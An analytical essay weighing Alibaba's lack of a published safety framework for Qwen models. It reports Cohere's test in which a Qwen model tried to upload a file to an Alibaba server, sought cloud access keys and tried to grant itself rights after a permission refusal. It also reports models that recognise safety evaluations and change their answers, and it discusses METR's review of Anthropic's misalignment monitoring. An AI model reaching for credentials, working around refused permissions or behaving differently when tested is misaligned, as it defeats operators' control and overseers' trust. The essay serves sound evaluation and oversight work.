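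To look for a trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own earlier command and had it finish the line hundreds of times. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), 23% to 36% of the completions targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to get credentials. When Cohere added the option that makes curl save a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, which is unsurprising because a download command needs an address. The more interesting change is that the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common of these addresses was an Alibaba file service.

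These percentages are far higher than one in 100,000 because Cohere had already written part of a network command. As Franzen notes, they don't measure how often the model would start such a command on its own.

In a separate offline test, the model tried to create a storage area in memory without administrator rights. When the system refused, it tried to give itself those rights inside an isolated part of the machine. Programmers use the same technique for legitimate reasons, but working around a refused permission is closer to what safety researchers mean by loss of control than sending a harmless string to the wrong place.

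### Doubts about the evidence

Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as "sovereign AI" and competes with Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). In the post about the test, Cohere called on governments to set requirements for where models come from, which would probably help its sales. But it also published the record of the incident and a script for repeating the follow-up tests, so others can check part of its work.

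Some security specialists were unimpressed, arguing that a model writing a rule about curl might reasonably run a curl command to see what it leaves in the logs. But Franzen points out that the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, and the model attempted an upload. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, called the finding "overblown" and guessed that the behavior was left over from training.

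Cornelißen lists further objections. Cohere published only one full record, which ends before the result of the command. Its script starts the model partway through a network command, just before the web address. The 64 addresses the model produced include Amazon and Microsoft servers as well as Alibaba's. The biggest gap is the lack of a published comparison with other models, including Cohere's own. If an American model sometimes tried to upload files to Amazon's cloud under the same conditions, the Qwen result would look much more ordinary.

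It isn't clear that the bucket existed. When VentureBeat, the technology news site Franzen writes for, checked the address after Cohere's announcement, Alibaba Cloud replied that there was no such bucket. This makes it less likely that the bucket was collecting stolen data, though it could have existed during the test. Le Recul raises a different worry, that a stranger could claim an unused address and receive whatever a Qwen model later sent there.

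According to Le Recul, Vals AI, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran its own inquiry and found no evidence that Qwen models maliciously contact China or try to extract sensitive data. It did see related behavior in a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the oddity may not be limited to one release.

Cohere doesn't claim to know whether the behavior was deliberate, and the most likely explanation seems to be that it is left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model in environments that used its own cloud storage, the model could have learned to produce addresses of that kind. Alibaba could probably find out by searching its training data for the address, but outsiders can't search that data. Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba a zero for explaining how it acquires training data. Alibaba did not answer VentureBeat or The Register before they published, and it is not known to have explained the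 behavior since.

### What a framework would have changed

A framework probably wouldn't have prevented the attempted upload. Sending a file to a server isn't a dangerous capability, and a developer could easily miss behavior this rare in its own tests. Flash-Next is also fairly small, activating only 6 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen3, pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Flash-Next would probably fall into the lowest tier under DeepSeek's policy.

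A framework could have helped more after the event. If Alibaba had published a model card for Flash-Next, as DeepSeek now promises to do for its releases, outsiders might have been able to compare Cohere's finding with Alibaba's record of how the model behaves when it has a terminal. A framework could also have named someone responsible for investigating outside reports, though it might not have obliged Alibaba to reply publicly to a competitor's blog post.

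Alibaba's silence is weak evidence that it hides problems. Many companies would decline to discuss a rival's marketing, and Alibaba's researchers voluntarily reported that the ROME agent had mined cryptocurrency. But they did so in a research paper on a subject they chose, and nothing Alibaba has published would require it to disclose the next incident.

Some concerns about Qwen fall outside the scope of frontier safety frameworks. Hirundo and Interpretic AI, which both publish modified Qwen models, released measurements of Qwen in October 2026. *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that Hirundo found censorship, political bias or propaganda-like framing in nearly nine out of ten responses from one Qwen model on sensitive geopolitical topics. Hirundo also found that an older coding model was 19% more likely to write vulnerable code for a "US defense contractor"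 than for a "Chinese defense contractor". That figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 11.9% or from 50% to 59.5%.

Hirundo sells a method for removing such behavior, and Interpretic AI has a similar interest in finding faults that a modified version can fix. But the political findings are easy to believe because China's testing standard penalizes models for violating "core socialist values". CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* also covers research in which Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. This matters to a newspaper or a school choosing a model, but a framework about weapons and cyberattacks wouldn't cover it.

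### What open weights offer in exchange

Cohere could investigate Flash-Next this way because the weights are open. It ran the model on its own machines, cut off the network, gave the model half-written commands and shared the results. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same. They can also keep an unchanged copy, so a test result from October still applies to that copy a year later.

Open weights also allow a stronger kind of safety test, in which an outsider trains away a model's refusals before testing it for dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state institute CAICT have tested open Qwen models without needing special access from Alibaba. For these models, outsiders can therefore partly make up for Alibaba's lack of published evaluations.

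Outside researchers can test an open Qwen model only after its release, when Alibaba can no longer recall the files. If a university found that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the same test would have been much more useful before the release, when only Alibaba could have run it. Openness is therefore a good substitute for disclosure only when a problem can be fixed afterwards.

Testers also have to know which version of Qwen they are testing. Le Recul counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and any of them may behave differently from the original. Pangeanic, a language-technology company, notes that Qwen3.8-Flash, which Alibaba sells as an online service, is based on Flash-Next but has built-in tools and a different configuration. A clean test result for the downloadable model may therefore not hold for the online service.

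Some models may also behave better during a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could recognize a safety evaluation and changed their answers. If Qwen models do this too, a good result in an obvious test would be less reassuring. Mixing test cases into ordinary work would help make the tests less obvious.

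Qwen4-Max offers fewer of these benefits because it is closed, so outsiders can't retrain it, run it offline or check whether it has changed since last month. Alibaba can monitor its use and fix a fault for all users at once, but the public can't verify that it does. A published framework would therefore add more to trust in Qwen4-Max than to trust in the small open models.

### How much is a published framework worth?

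Anthropic has one of the most detailed frameworks and the highest safety grade in the July index, but even its assurances were only partly supported by an outside review. On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

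METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A skeptic could fairly conclude that a framework provides little assurance. If a company with a detailed policy and regular risk reports can't show that its methods would detect a serious problem, a shorter document from Alibaba might provide even less. Cohere's framework got the lowest score from Stelling and colleagues.

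But Anthropic had published how large it thought the risk was and why, so METR could accept the conclusion, reject much of the reasoning and explain the difference. Customers and regulators now know more about Anthropic's weaknesses. Nobody could write a comparable review of Alibaba from its one-sentence conclusion about Qwen4-Max.

This is a good reply, but it supports something more demanding than a framework, because METR's criticism depended on a detailed report about particular models and on access to material that Anthropic kept from the public. A policy that set thresholds but never led to published results would have given METR much less to examine. Alibaba could publish a risk report without a framework, but it could then choose its standard after seeing the results.

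METR's reasoning is also somewhat reassuring about Qwen. If limited capability keeps the risk from Anthropic's models low, the same is probably true of Qwen4-Max, which is weaker on most tests. But this argument covers only harm from a model's own aims, not misuse by criminals, and limited capability will protect people less with each new generation of models.

### A bank chooses a model

Suppose a European bank wants an AI agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their accounts and drafts replies for an employee to check. It is deciding whether to download Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and run it on its own servers, or pay Alibaba for access to Qwen4-Max.

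If the bank hosts the model, it can find out most of what it needs to know by itself. It can run the model on a few thousand old complaints and compare the drafts with what its staff wrote. It should then decide what the agent is allowed to do. This agent needs to look up an account and save a draft, but it doesn't need a terminal. Without one, it could write an upload command like the one Cohere saw but couldn't run it.

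If the bank later wants the agent to run commands, Cornelißen suggests blocking all outgoing connections except those the task requires, and separately blocking the address that provides cloud access keys. Cornelißen also recommends keeping real passwords out of the test environment and recording every command, including blocked ones, since Cohere noticed the upload only because it could see blocked calls.

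With 20,000 complaints a week and 50 actions for each, the agent would take a million actions a week. If Cohere's upper limit applied to this work, the bank would see at most about ten suspicious attempts a week, all blocked and recorded. The true number could easily be zero, because Cohere's figure comes from its own evaluations, not from customer complaints.

With Alibaba's service, the bank gets a more capable model and doesn't have to buy hardware. But its customers' data go to Alibaba, and the bank can't block or record what happens there. It can measure the quality of the drafts as before, though it has to repeat the test whenever Alibaba changes the model. For nearly everything else, it depends on what Alibaba is willing to show or promise. The table lists evidence the bank could ask for or gather.

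| Subject | If the bank hosts Qwen | If the bank uses Alibaba's service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Proof that the files match Alibaba's original release | The exact version, with notice before any change |
| Quality of the work | The bank's own tests on old complaints | The same tests, repeated after each change |
| Customers' data | The bank's network rules and records of blocked connections | Where Alibaba stores the data, for how long and who can see them, confirmed by an outside auditor |
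| Unexpected behavior | Alibaba's explanation of Cohere's finding, and comparisons with other models | Results for the hosted version with its tools switched on |
| Dangerous capabilities | Alibaba's test results, including tests after further training | The tests behind Alibaba's statement to Reuters, and whether the tested version could refuse |
| Alibaba's response | What result would have stopped the open release | What result would lead it to restrict the model, and who decides |
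| Incidents | A public notice to everyone who has downloaded the model | Written notice within a fixed number of days |
| EU law | Whether Alibaba considers the model below the systemic-risk level, and why | Whether Alibaba has notified the European Commission about Qwen4-Max |

A careful bank could choose the self-hosted model without getting all of this. It can gather the evidence on identity, quality and data itself, and dangerous capabilities have little to do with answering complaints. It would be unwise to use the hosted service without firm answers on data, changes and incidents. A large customer might get those answers in a contract, even from a company that publishes very little.

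But Alibaba could keep every promise in its contract with the bank and still release an open model that helps criminals break into the bank's systems. The bank can't prevent that by choosing a different supplier, because the criminals could still use Alibaba's model. So a single customer has little reason to use its bargaining power to ask for thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, even though customers as a group would benefit.

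A public body has more reason to insist, because it has to consider everyone who might be attacked. A health ministry buying the same service could require bidders to have published capability thresholds and test results for the model on offer. DeepSeek's new policy would partly meet that requirement, but Alibaba could not currently meet it.
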